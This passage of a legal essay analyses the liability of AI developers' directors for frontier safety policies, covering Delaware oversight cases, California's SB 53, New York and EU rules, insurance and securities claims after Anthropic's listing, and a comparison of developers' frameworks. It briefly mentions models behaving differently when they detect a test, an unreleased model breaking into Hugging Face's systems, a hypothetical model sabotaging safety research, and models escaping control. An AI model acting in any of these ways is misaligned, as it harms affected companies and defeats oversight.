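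Neither Will nor Glasscock ruled that business risk can never lead to oversight liability. Will wrote that corporate governance "must evolve" as the law on cybersecurity develops, but added that the growing danger did not make bad faith easier to plead. Glasscock called the matter an open question. In the 2026 Boeing case, Vice Chancellor Zurn quoted his remark that "an extreme hypothetical" might lead to liability.

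He did not describe such a case. The scale of the harm cannot be enough on its own to make a case extreme in this sense, even if a disaster kills thousands of people. Will cited an earlier decision that held that the size of the eventual loss is not a basis for liability unless only a breach of duty could explain the board's ignorance. A plaintiff would need to show that the directors understood the danger and deliberately did nothing about it.

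The Boeing opinion gives some support for treating a warning as a red flag even when nothing illegal has occurred. Under the Delaware Court of Chancery's red-flag test, a warning of "a risk of serious corporate trauma" can be enough, and that phrase does not mention illegality. If a developer's directors read a credible internal estimate that their next model had a one-in-ten chance of causing mass deaths, and approved its release without discussion, a judge could treat the estimate as a red flag without finding that anyone broke a statute. However, this argument rests on one phrase in a case that the directors won.

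A plaintiff would also have difficulty if a criminal caused the harm. Glasscock doubted that a crime by an outsider has a close enough connection to the board, and he quoted Will's remark that Marriott was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". He had this doubt even though SolarWinds was more than a victim, since its product carried the attack to its customers. AI safety policies exist largely to prevent outsiders from misusing models, so directors would raise this defence after a terrorist attack or a cyberattack. The defence would not help them if a model caused the harm without a malicious user, for example by sabotaging the company's own safety research.

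### The clinical trial at Clovis

A company's chosen standard can matter much more if a regulator backs it. Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market, and its prospects depended largely on a lung-cancer treatment called Roci. Before a clinical trial begins, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the company to agree to a protocol for running the trial and measuring success. Clovis chose to measure success using RECIST, a widely used set of criteria, rather than lesser-known or custom-made ones. According to the stockholders, RECIST counted a tumour as having shrunk only if a later scan confirmed it.

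Clovis's managers counted unconfirmed results too, and the board's papers showed this. One slide labelled Roci's response rate "Unconfirmed", and another compared a Roci figure that combined confirmed and unconfirmed responses with a confirmed figure for its main competitor. In public, the company kept reporting that around 60% of patients had responded. In November 2015 it disclosed that the confirmed rate could be as low as 28%. Its share price fell by 70%, wiping out more than $1 billion of its market value.

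Vice Chancellor Slights let the oversight claim go ahead in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019). He distinguished business risk from compliance with positive law, as Will and Glasscock later did, and treated the clinical trial as a matter of legal compliance.

Slights did not hold that breaking a company's own protocol is enough, which limits the case as a precedent for AI even though Clovis itself selected the standard it broke. He described the failure as one to comply with "the RECIST protocol and associated FDA regulations", and he joined the two in similar words elsewhere in the opinion. He also accepted the stockholders' allegation that the FDA would not approve a drug if the company departed from the protocol, and he relied on claims that the directors had let Clovis mislead both the regulator and investors.

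The company denied that the FDA required confirmed results at that stage of its review. Slights could not resolve the dispute before hearing evidence, so he assumed the stockholders were right. The ruling therefore doesn't settle how much legal backing a company's chosen standard needs before breaching it is unlawful. It does show that a company can make a standard legally binding on itself by choosing it within a regulated process.

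### What California's SB 53 requires

California has created a process of that kind for AI. In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, usually called SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI.

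The heaviest duties apply to companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it deals with catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

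The statute lists subjects that the framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's own use of them. The company decides the content, such as how capable a model must be to count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches that level. If it then fails to comply with its own framework, it breaks the law.

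No California statute requires the developer in the earlier example to run any biological-weapons tests. But if its framework promises forty and staff run twenty, the company has violated SB 53. If it first amends the framework to require twenty, it complies. SB 53 also requires the company to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

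SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. These prohibitions do not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The statute penalises the company, not its directors. It gives stockholders no right to sue under it, but they do not need one to bring an oversight claim in Delaware. In the AmerisourceBergen cases, stockholders used violations of laws that the government enforces as evidence that the directors had been disloyal.

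California's rule is fairly similar to Clovis in that the company chooses the standard and the law then requires the company to follow it. California's rule is more direct because the statute itself makes breaking the framework a violation, whereas the Clovis stockholders had to connect the protocol to the FDA's regulations. But a developer does not need California's approval to release a model, so a breach would not threaten the whole product as it did at Clovis.

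A developer can also make its framework hard to violate by wording it vaguely. A sentence such as "we run evaluations appropriate to the model's capabilities" satisfies the duty to describe an approach but gives the attorney general little to enforce. The framework must still address the subjects listed in the statute, but a careful lawyer can write one that complies and commits the developer to much less than a typical safety policy did in 2024.

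The Stanford Law School post argues that SB 53 ties a covered board's oversight duty to compliance with a statute. It advises general counsel to present AI safety to directors as a compliance and safety obligation rather than a business risk. That is good advice for getting a board's attention, but it also takes away the defence that succeeded in SolarWinds, because a director who has heard the general counsel call a safeguard a legal requirement cannot easily say later that she thought it was optional.

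### New York, the European Union and federal preemption

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's model. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

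The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the company's own policy allowed, but later amendments removed this ban. The ban would have given Delaware judges an outside standard of safety that a developer could not escape by rewriting its own policy.

The European Union's AI Act directly imposes duties on companies that sell access in Europe to the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show compliance through the code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign still has these duties and must prove in another way that it meets them.

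Developers that sign the code's safety chapter commit to write, implement and update a safety and security framework. A signatory that ignores its framework does not automatically violate the Act, but it loses its easiest way to prove compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than California's $1 million. The British fine in the Marriott case suggests that a Delaware judge would probably care more about whether the directors knew of the violation than about the law being European.

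The code also calls for signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk at a senior level, such as to a risk or audit committee of the board. SB 53 largely leaves the board's role to the company. The code does not require the full board to vote on the framework, so a company could comply by having a committee receive regular reports on a document that executives control.

Federal law could displace the state statutes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft legislation overriding many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's SB 53 stayed in place. Preemption would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law. Newsom had defended the law partly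 by arguing that no comprehensive federal framework existed.

If SB 53 no longer applied and nothing replaced it, a developer that breached its framework would again be breaking only its own policy, as SolarWinds did when it neglected its committee charters. If Congress passed its own version, the legal duty would continue. Directors can plan for either result, but a board that adopts a policy because SB 53 requires one should know that the requirement may end while the policy is still in force.

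### Anthropic's separate documents

A company can break its board-adopted policy without breaking California law, because that policy need not be the same document as the framework that state law requires. Anthropic writes in a footnote to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that, where SB 53 or a similar law sets specific thresholds for catastrophic risk, it addresses "those requirements in separate compliance frameworks". It published one for California, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025.

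The statutory document has legal force and covers a wider range of disasters than the board's voluntary policy. The voluntary policy defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 60 people might not meet that definition, but it would meet California's.

If Anthropic's staff miss a step that appears only in the voluntary policy, the company has broken its own rule but no California law, and its directors can rely on SolarWinds. Missing a step that is also in the compliance framework violates SB 53. A director reading a quarterly report of breaches would need to know which document each breach concerned, but the policy does not require the report to include that information.

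California's attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is part of the statutory framework. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition. Anthropic also concedes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". The company would reply that the statute requires a framework and that it has published one as a separate document under a different name. That seems the stronger argument, though it would be weaker for a developer that had never told the public which document was its statutory framework.

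A breach of the voluntary policy is more likely to lead to a legal violation through SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The ban covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in general, not only what it says about its statutory framework. Skipping a test that only the voluntary policy requires may be lawful, but publishing a report that implies the company ran the test may violate SB 53. Directors who reviewed that report after reading an internal notice of the missed test would have difficulty defending their conduct.

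Anthropic's rules guarantee its directors a vote on the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy but not on the compliance framework that California can enforce. The policy does not extend its board-approval requirement to the compliance frameworks, and SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance but does not require a board vote.

A company may have good reasons for this arrangement, since lawyers have to update a compliance document whenever a regulator changes a form, and few directors would improve it by voting on each revision. But directors who get quarterly updates on possible breaches of the voluntary policy need at least as good a way to learn of breaches of the compliance frameworks, because a stockholder could use those much more easily in a suit against them.

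### Misleading promises and the Federal Trade Commission

Consumer-protection law can also create legal duties from a voluntary policy. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This applies even to promises that no law required the company to make. For years the Commission has pursued companies that broke their own privacy policies, and state attorneys general have similar powers.

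Deception is harder to prove when a company breaks a safety framework than when it breaks a privacy policy. Customers who hand over personal data care what the company does with it, but fewer people choose a chatbot because of its maker's rules on biological weapons, so the Commission might struggle to show that the promise affected their decisions. The framework may matter more to business and government customers, particularly if a salesperson mentioned it. It would also be difficult to argue that Anthropic deceived anybody by missing one of its roadmap goals, which it does not present as firm commitments, while a flat statement that the company tests every model before release would be easier to enforce.

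CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations and wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the Commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena does not prove wrongdoing, but Glasscock counted one among the warnings in *Teamsters v. Chou*, so the directors of both companies would be wise to discuss these subpoenas and record what they did about them.

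An investigation of this kind would change the directors' position most if it ended in a consent order, a settlement whose terms the company must obey. Zharov gives the example of Facebook, which agreed in 2012 to an order about sharing users' information with third parties and later violated it. He lists the resulting stockholder suit among the oversight claims that survived. If an AI developer settled by agreeing to follow its published safety policy, every later breach of the policy could also violate the order, and the directors could no longer call the policy voluntary.

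Until then, the Marriott case protects directors who do not know that a promise has become misleading. That protection would be weak for a board that approved the promise and received reports that the company was not keeping it. Investors can also bring their own claims over false safety statements without relying on oversight law.

### What the board's vote changes

These legal duties apply whether or not the board adopts the policy. SB 53 applies even to a framework that only the chief executive approved. The European rules apply to the company that provides the model, and the Commission can pursue a misleading promise no matter who wrote it. Directors who learn of a violation must still respond, even if the board declined to adopt the policy.

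Directors also can't make safety less important to the business by declining to adopt the policy. In a 2023 opinion about Walmart and opioids, which Zharov quotes, the Court of Chancery said a company can mark a risk as essential by, for example, having a "set of policies that call out an issue as a priority" or boasting of its proficiency in the area. Any developer that publishes a safety framework has probably done both, even if its directors have never read it.

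A board's vote for a safety policy could matter more where no statute applies. The Delaware Supreme Court has listed ignoring a known duty as an example of bad faith, separate from intending to break positive law. In SolarWinds, the Delaware Court of Chancery assumed without deciding that the directors had a known duty to act on cybersecurity. A stockholder could argue that an AI developer's directors clearly had such a duty on safety, because they voted for a policy requiring them to act once a model crossed a threshold.

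This is the best argument that adoption itself creates a duty, but it has a serious weakness. Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, and a policy they can repeal next month does not obviously add to those duties. At most, the policy is evidence of what the directors thought the company's interests required. That evidence loses most of its force if they vote to change the rule. If they keep the rule and ignore a breach, a judge could infer that they knew they ought to act, although the rulings in SolarWinds and Marriott suggest that most judges would also want to see a violation of the law.

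Before voting, a director should therefore find out which of the company's safety promises the law already enforces. She needs prompt reports of any breach of those promises, with a lawyer's view of whether the breach is illegal, whether or not the board adopts the policy. For the remaining promises, adoption adds a modest risk that a court will treat a known breach as bad faith. She can reduce that risk by making sure the board either enforces each promise or changes it.

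## How much directors can lose, and through which claims

Directors who lose an oversight case could owe the company everything their misconduct cost it, which may be hundreds of millions of dollars. But outside directors (those who are not also executives) very rarely pay anything themselves, because judges dismiss most oversight suits, the rest usually settle, and insurers provide much of the money. Investor suits over what the company said about safety are a more realistic threat, because in one kind, directors must prove that they were careful.

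### How often oversight suits survive

Shapira (2025) writes in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that more oversight suits have survived in recent years because judges looked harder at what boards had done and gave stockholders more access to internal documents. Delaware's legislature has since cut back that access. Shapira also writes that virtually every corporate disaster now leads to an oversight suit. An AI developer's directors should therefore expect one after a serious accident, whether or not they adopted the safety policy.

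The chance that such a suit would survive is harder to estimate. Since 2019, judges have let claims proceed against directors of Blue Bell, Clovis, Boeing, AmerisourceBergen and Regions. They have dismissed claims against directors of Marriott, SolarWinds, NiSource, Walgreens and Skechers, and against Boeing's directors in a second suit. This nearly even split probably overstates the chance of survival, because lawyers write little about ordinary dismissals. Libson and Parchomovsky found that suits over commercial risk all failed, which is a better guide for a developer that has broken no law.

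Even an exact survival rate would be a poor guide to a particular board's risk. Weinstein and colleagues report that the judge in the Walgreens case complained that stockholders file these claims "reflexively" after any government investigation or large settlement. Such weak suits lower the average survival rate. The judge also suggested that valid claims require a corporate "calamity" and an injury that is more than financial. A misused AI model that killed people would meet that description, so the directors' chances of dismissal would be worse than average.

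### What the settlements cost, and who paid

Some of the surviving suits ended in large settlements. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million in 2020. In 2025 Meta's directors settled a suit over users' privacy for $190 million, after the trial began. Wells Fargo received $240 million to end derivative suits over accounts its employees had opened without customers' consent. Insurers paid that settlement and Boeing's, which was $237.5 million.

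Few of these cases reach a judgment, so courts have not settled how to calculate damages. Shapira lists two open questions: what kind of causation a plaintiff must prove, and how to measure the loss if the company profited from breaking the rules. Suppose a developer skips a legally required test, releases a model three months early and earns an extra $3 billion, then pays $2 billion in fines and settlements. The directors could argue that the company gained $1 billion overall and has no loss to recover. A judge might reject that argument because accepting it would reward the most profitable violations, but neither side could predict the result with confidence.

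### What the company may reimburse

A company can indemnify its directors, which means reimbursing what a lawsuit costs them. Section 145 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a company pay a director's legal fees during the case if she promises to repay them if she turns out not to qualify for indemnification. If she wins, the company must reimburse her expenses.

In a derivative suit, the statute lets the company cover a director's expenses but not a judgment or settlement, because the company would be paying damages to itself. If a court finds her liable to the company, she needs the court's permission even to recover her expenses. In a suit by outsiders or investors, the company may also pay judgments and settlements, provided that she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her conduct was not against the company's interests.

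Directors found to have acted in bad faith can therefore lose both the protection of the exculpation clause and much of their indemnification. Insurance covers most of the resulting exposure. Delaware lets a company insure its directors even against losses it could not itself reimburse, which is how insurers came to pay Boeing.

### Directors' insurance and its exclusions

Side A of a typical directors' and officers' insurance policy covers directors when the company cannot pay for them, because the law forbids it or the company is bankrupt. Other parts repay the company for what it pays on its directors' behalf and cover the company itself in securities suits. These parts often share one limit, and legal fees count against it, so a long case can use up money that directors hoped to settle with.

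Most directors' and officers' insurance policies exclude deliberate fraud, crimes and personal profits the director had no right to. Some also exclude wilful violations of law. The exclusions don't usually name bad faith, but they may cover the facts that prove it. A director who knowingly let the company ignore a safety statute could fall within an exclusion for wilful violations.

Such an exclusion normally takes effect only after a final court ruling that the director did what the exclusion describes. A settlement involves no such ruling, so directors who settle before judgment usually keep their cover. Plaintiffs also have an incentive to settle, because a complete victory at trial could release the insurer and leave them to collect from the directors personally. In *RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the state's public policy does not forbid insuring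 directors against liability for fraud, which made their cover more secure.

Board adoption could make a small difference here. Minutes showing that directors read a notice of a legal violation and decided to ignore it are the kind of evidence that could turn an insured settlement into an uninsured judgment.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI claims. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drew up an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' cover. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. These apply to general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, so they do not affect directors' cover.

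Berkley's wording would leave an AI developer's directors with almost no insurance, since nearly everything the company does involves AI. The company would have to negotiate to have the exclusion removed or find another insurer. Since 2022 Delaware has also let companies cover their directors through insurers that the companies own, subject to some limits. The AI clause in a new director's policy could easily change her exposure more than a board vote on the safety framework would, so it makes sense for her to read the clause first.

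### When directors pay from their own pockets

*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, identified thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or legal costs with their own money. The best known are Enron, where ten directors together paid about $13 million, and WorldCom, where twelve together paid about $25 million. Both companies collapsed after accounting frauds.

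The study concluded that most outside directors mainly faced lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputations. They were at real risk of paying personally when the company was insolvent, the claims exceeded the insurance, and the directors had enough money to be worth pursuing. The study is twenty years old and predates the recent growth in oversight suits, but in most of the large settlements since then, the companies were also solvent and their insurers paid.

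An AI catastrophe could produce all of those conditions at once. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover such an incident. The warning concerns the company's liability for the harm, not its directors' insurance. But if the harm bankrupted the company, its promise to indemnify its directors would be worth little.

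Anthropic has a great deal of money to lose before its directors' own money is at risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash at $131 billion before it sold shares to the public, and the company raised about $118 billion more in November. But he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, which the company would need continuing revenue to meet. A disaster that led governments to shut down its models could therefore exhaust its cash faster than the balance suggests. A less wealthy developer would be at greater risk of running out.

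### Section 11 and the registration statement

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which describes the business and its risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover their losses if the statement contained a materially false claim or left out a material fact that it needed to include. Investors do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company is liable even if it was careful. Each director is also liable unless she proves due diligence, which means that she investigated reasonably and believed, on reasonable grounds, that the statement was true when it took effect. For passages that an expert such as an auditor has certified, she only has to prove that she had no reasonable grounds for doubt.

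Ignorance is a poor defence to a Section 11 claim, because the statute puts the burden on directors to look for problems. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court in New York held an outside director liable although he had joined the board shortly before the offering and had relied on assurances from the company's officers. He would probably have faced little risk under Delaware's oversight rules, because nobody had shown him the problem.

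An exculpation clause does not protect directors either, because the liability comes from a federal statute. The Securities and Exchange Commission considers a company's promise to indemnify directors for Securities Act liability unenforceable, so directors depend heavily on insurance. An outside director who did not know that the statement was false normally owes damages only in proportion to her responsibility. The WorldCom directors paid to settle section 11 claims over bonds the company sold before its collapse.

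### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic's registration statement took effect on November 18, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced two days later that the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each had closed. If all the buyers could blame a false statement for their losses, damages would be about $1.1 billion for every dollar lost per share, which is more than directors' insurance usually covers. Plaintiffs would normally seek payment first from the company, which has far more money than its directors.

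Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale that Anthropic did not register, so Section 11 does not cover that purchase. Ordinary investors may also find Section 11 harder to use over time, because they must show that their shares came from the registered sale, and those shares will mix with others on the market.

The risk to directors depends on what the filing said about safety. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". An investor would struggle to prove such a general phrase false. The account of the release process is more specific. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the filing describes a team that analyses each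 model, before release, for capabilities that could help cyberattackers, and a board committee that helps to oversee model safety and security.

If the team had skipped one of those analyses before November 18, the account could have been false when the statement took effect. By contrast, the filing says the company decides on development and deployment case by case, and may delay, restrict or withhold a model. A later decision to release a risky model would not make that passage false.

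The founders also claim in their letter that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). Investors could check this claim. Directors preparing to rely on due diligence would want to have seen evidence of the safeguards and the lost revenue.

Warnings can also protect them. The filing devotes about 94 pages to risk factors, by Nolan's count, and says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Gadinis notes that the filing also discloses that models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that monitoring does not cover every deployment. These disclosures are more useful than a general warning because they describe existing problems. In cases about data leaks at Google and Facebook, federal appeals judges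 in California held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something as a possibility when it has already happened.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger considerably and treats alignment, the problem of making models behave as intended, as mostly routine. An investor could make the same complaint after an accident. That claim would be difficult to win, and much harder to prove than the skipped analysis, because a court would have to decide how worried a reasonable company should have sounded.

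### How adoption affects the due-diligence defence

A director can face section 11 liability for a statement about the safety policy in a registration statement, even if the board never adopted the policy. She can be liable because she was a director when the registration statement took effect.

Adoption affects how well a director can defend herself. A director who has read the policy, received quarterly updates and asked about exceptions has already done much of the investigation that the defence requires. If the updates showed no breach, she has good reason to believe the statements in the filing. A director who left the subject to management would have to do that work in the weeks before the filing, or rely on assurances as the director in *BarChris* did.

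The updates would hurt her if they contradicted the filing. A director who had read in September that staff skipped a test could not reasonably believe an October filing that said the company ran every test. In principle, she can avoid this problem by insisting that the company correct the filing before it takes effect. Directors who receive no reports cannot do this, so adoption is more likely to help directors than to harm them under section 11.

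### Section 10(b) and the Boeing comparison

Once a company's shares are trading, investors usually sue under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Commission's Rule 10b-5. They cover everything a company tells the market, including press releases, interviews and a safety policy on its website. Investors must prove that a statement was materially misleading, that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless, not merely careless, and that the deception caused their losses. Federal law also requires the complaint to state specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness.

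The 2024 Boeing accident led to investor claims in federal court and oversight claims in Delaware. The investors accused the company of misleading them about its commitment to safety after the two earlier crashes. Their claims survived a motion to dismiss, while the oversight claims failed. The individual defendants in the federal case were executives, not outside directors.

The results are consistent because the cases involved different questions. The Delaware case depended on whether the directors had acted in good faith, and the Court of Chancery wrote that the stockholders themselves had described "a board that was attentive to safety". An executive at a company with such a board can still overstate the condition of its factories to investors.

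Boeing's exposure in the federal case therefore came from its public statements, and it would have been much the same if no director had voted on a safety policy. Similarly, if an AI developer claims in a published safety framework that it tests every model, the claim can mislead investors whether the board or the chief executive approved it.

Adoption could make it easier for investors to sue the directors personally, though. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under Rule 10b-5. If a board reserves the power to approve every word of a published policy, investors can argue that its members made the statements in it. The directors would answer that the company published the policy in its own name and that no single director controlled the text. The added risk is probably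 small, because directors of listed companies already sign the annual report, which is likely to describe the company's approach to safety.

Investors would still have to prove intent or recklessness. Reports to the board work against directors more clearly here than under section 11. A director who never learned of the skipped test may have been careless, but one who read about it and then approved a statement that every test took place has no obvious innocent explanation. Directors are safer if they check the company's public statements, as well as its safeguards, after every confirmed breach.

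A listed company has more public statements about safety to keep accurate. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Gadinis expects investors to ask Anthropic many more questions about safety now that its shares trade, and expects the company to answer them, partly to build trust. Each answer must match both the policy and what staff actually do. If the board loosens the policy in June and the website shows the old text until September, the company could mislead investors all summer, even though the decision itself was lawful.

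### Suits over the public benefit

Anthropic's listing also changed who can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public good. Before the listing, section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law allowed such a suit only by stockholders who owned at least 2% of the company's shares, which would have cost about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 funding round. Now that the shares are listed, stockholders need to own either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys roughly 24,100 shares, which many pension funds and some individuals could afford.

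Far more plaintiffs can therefore sue, but their chances of winning have not improved, because the statute protects balancing decisions as strongly as before. Gadinis cites *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a July 2026 ruling in which the Delaware Court of Chancery contrasted the directors of public benefit corporations with those of traditional corporations, who must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". This difference gives Anthropic's directors a legal reason to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it does not establish how much lower.

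A plaintiff in such a suit would more realistically seek a court order than money. The order might, for example, require the directors to reconsider a decision to loosen the safety policy, taking the public's interests into account. The directors could comply without losing much personally.

The agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust is much harder for investors to enforce. Sharma reports that outside stockholders must hold at least 10% of a defined pool of votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case. A fund with $2 million in shares could therefore challenge how directors balanced safety and profit, but could not enforce the agreement under which the Trust chooses most of those directors.

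### A court that can penalise carelessness

American directors rely heavily on the legal distinction between carelessness and bad faith, which some other countries draw differently. In Australia, section 180 of the Corporations Act requires directors to use reasonable care and diligence. The securities regulator, ASIC, can sue directors who fail to do so, and a court can fine them or ban them from managing companies. An Australian company cannot exempt its directors from liability to the company, as a Delaware company can in its charter, and it cannot pay these fines for them.

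In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), the court applied that standard to former directors and executives of Star Entertainment, a casino company, including the chief executive, Matt Bekier. ASIC accused them of dealing inadequately with the risks of money laundering and criminal associations, and did not need to prove bad faith.

According to Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, the Federal Court accepted in the same judgment that directors now commonly use AI to read their board papers, but criticised a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy. Neely notes that the court did not hold a board liable for using such a tool. He recommends minutes that would let a stranger tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning.

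That advice fits a vote on a safety framework well. In Australia, a director who approved a long framework after reading only an AI summary could face a penalty for that alone. In an earlier case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The court held that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice. It declared that the non-executive directors had broken the law but did not fine them.

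Formal adoption would therefore be a bigger legal risk for Australian directors than for Delaware directors, because it gives a court a document that the Australian directors should have understood. Leaving the framework to management would not remove the risk, because reasonable care also includes overseeing the company's most serious dangers. Directors under the Australian standard would do better to adopt a framework short enough to read in full and to record the questions they asked about it.

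## Whether directors are safer leaving the policy to management

At most of the large AI developers, executives control the safety policy and directors hear about it from them. Those directors' legal risk depends less on who is formally responsible for the policy than on whether the board gets regular reports and responds to them. Directors who decline to adopt the policy must still monitor safety. They also leave decisions to executives, whom a company's charter cannot protect from liability as fully as it can protect directors.

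### Who controls the policy at each developer

Anthropic's rule that the board must approve every change is unusual. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews each covered release and each proposed change to the framework, but it only makes recommendations. Executives appoint its members and can decide without it.

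OpenAI's directors oversee this process through a Safety and Security Committee. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, but sets no timetable for briefing it. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches and correct the ones it confirms, while Anthropic also promises to tell its board about them.

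OpenAI has a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). It is the company's framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European code of practice. The legal department oversees changes to it. Material changes go "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of the Irish subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in Europe. As at Anthropic, no rule guarantees OpenAI's directors a vote on the document that California can enforce.

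Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is vaguer about who decides. The company assesses whether its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and "the appropriate governance function" can exempt a low-risk release from a full assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in a newsletter on AI risk, is positive about the latest version overall but calls its new governance section "thin". Google DeepMind lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, so a board that had to approve each version would have voted on three revisions in less than two years.

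*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists accountability and regular updating among the features that developers' policies share. The companies arrange both differently. For Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the table describes the frameworks they published in 2025, which they may have revised since.

| Developer and document | Who decides | What reaches the board |
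|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or a designee, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can review decisions and demand reports; the board can reverse decisions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Legal department oversees changes | Material changes, "for oversight" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | The company; a "governance function" can excuse low-risk releases from assessment | No board decision in the rules on accepting risk |
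| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A leadership team approves releases | No regular report specified |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Executive officers or their delegates approve releases; the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes | General board oversight and internal audit |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Senior executives review test results and decide on releases | No regular report specified |
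| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Staff whom the company designates as "risk owners" manage each risk | No regular report specified |

Directors may still be well informed at a company whose framework gives them no role, because an audit or risk committee can receive the same information under its own charter. But if a stockholder sued, those directors would have to prove they were informed from the committee's papers, since the framework would not help them.

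### OpenAI's rewrite of its rules

OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the rewrite on August 18 because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because a forthcoming model, Astra, appeared to be near Critical, the framework's highest danger level for cyberattacks.

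OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, keeping its largest planned training run on hold, and tightening security and monitoring. The post does not mention the board. Directors may have been closely involved, but the framework did not require executives to consult them.

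OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update it again before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to such a model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level, and eleven days later it was still planning the update. A stockholder could do little with this, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, not promised to. But directors who had adopted the framework would have had a reason to ask, well before August, who was writing the missing rules.

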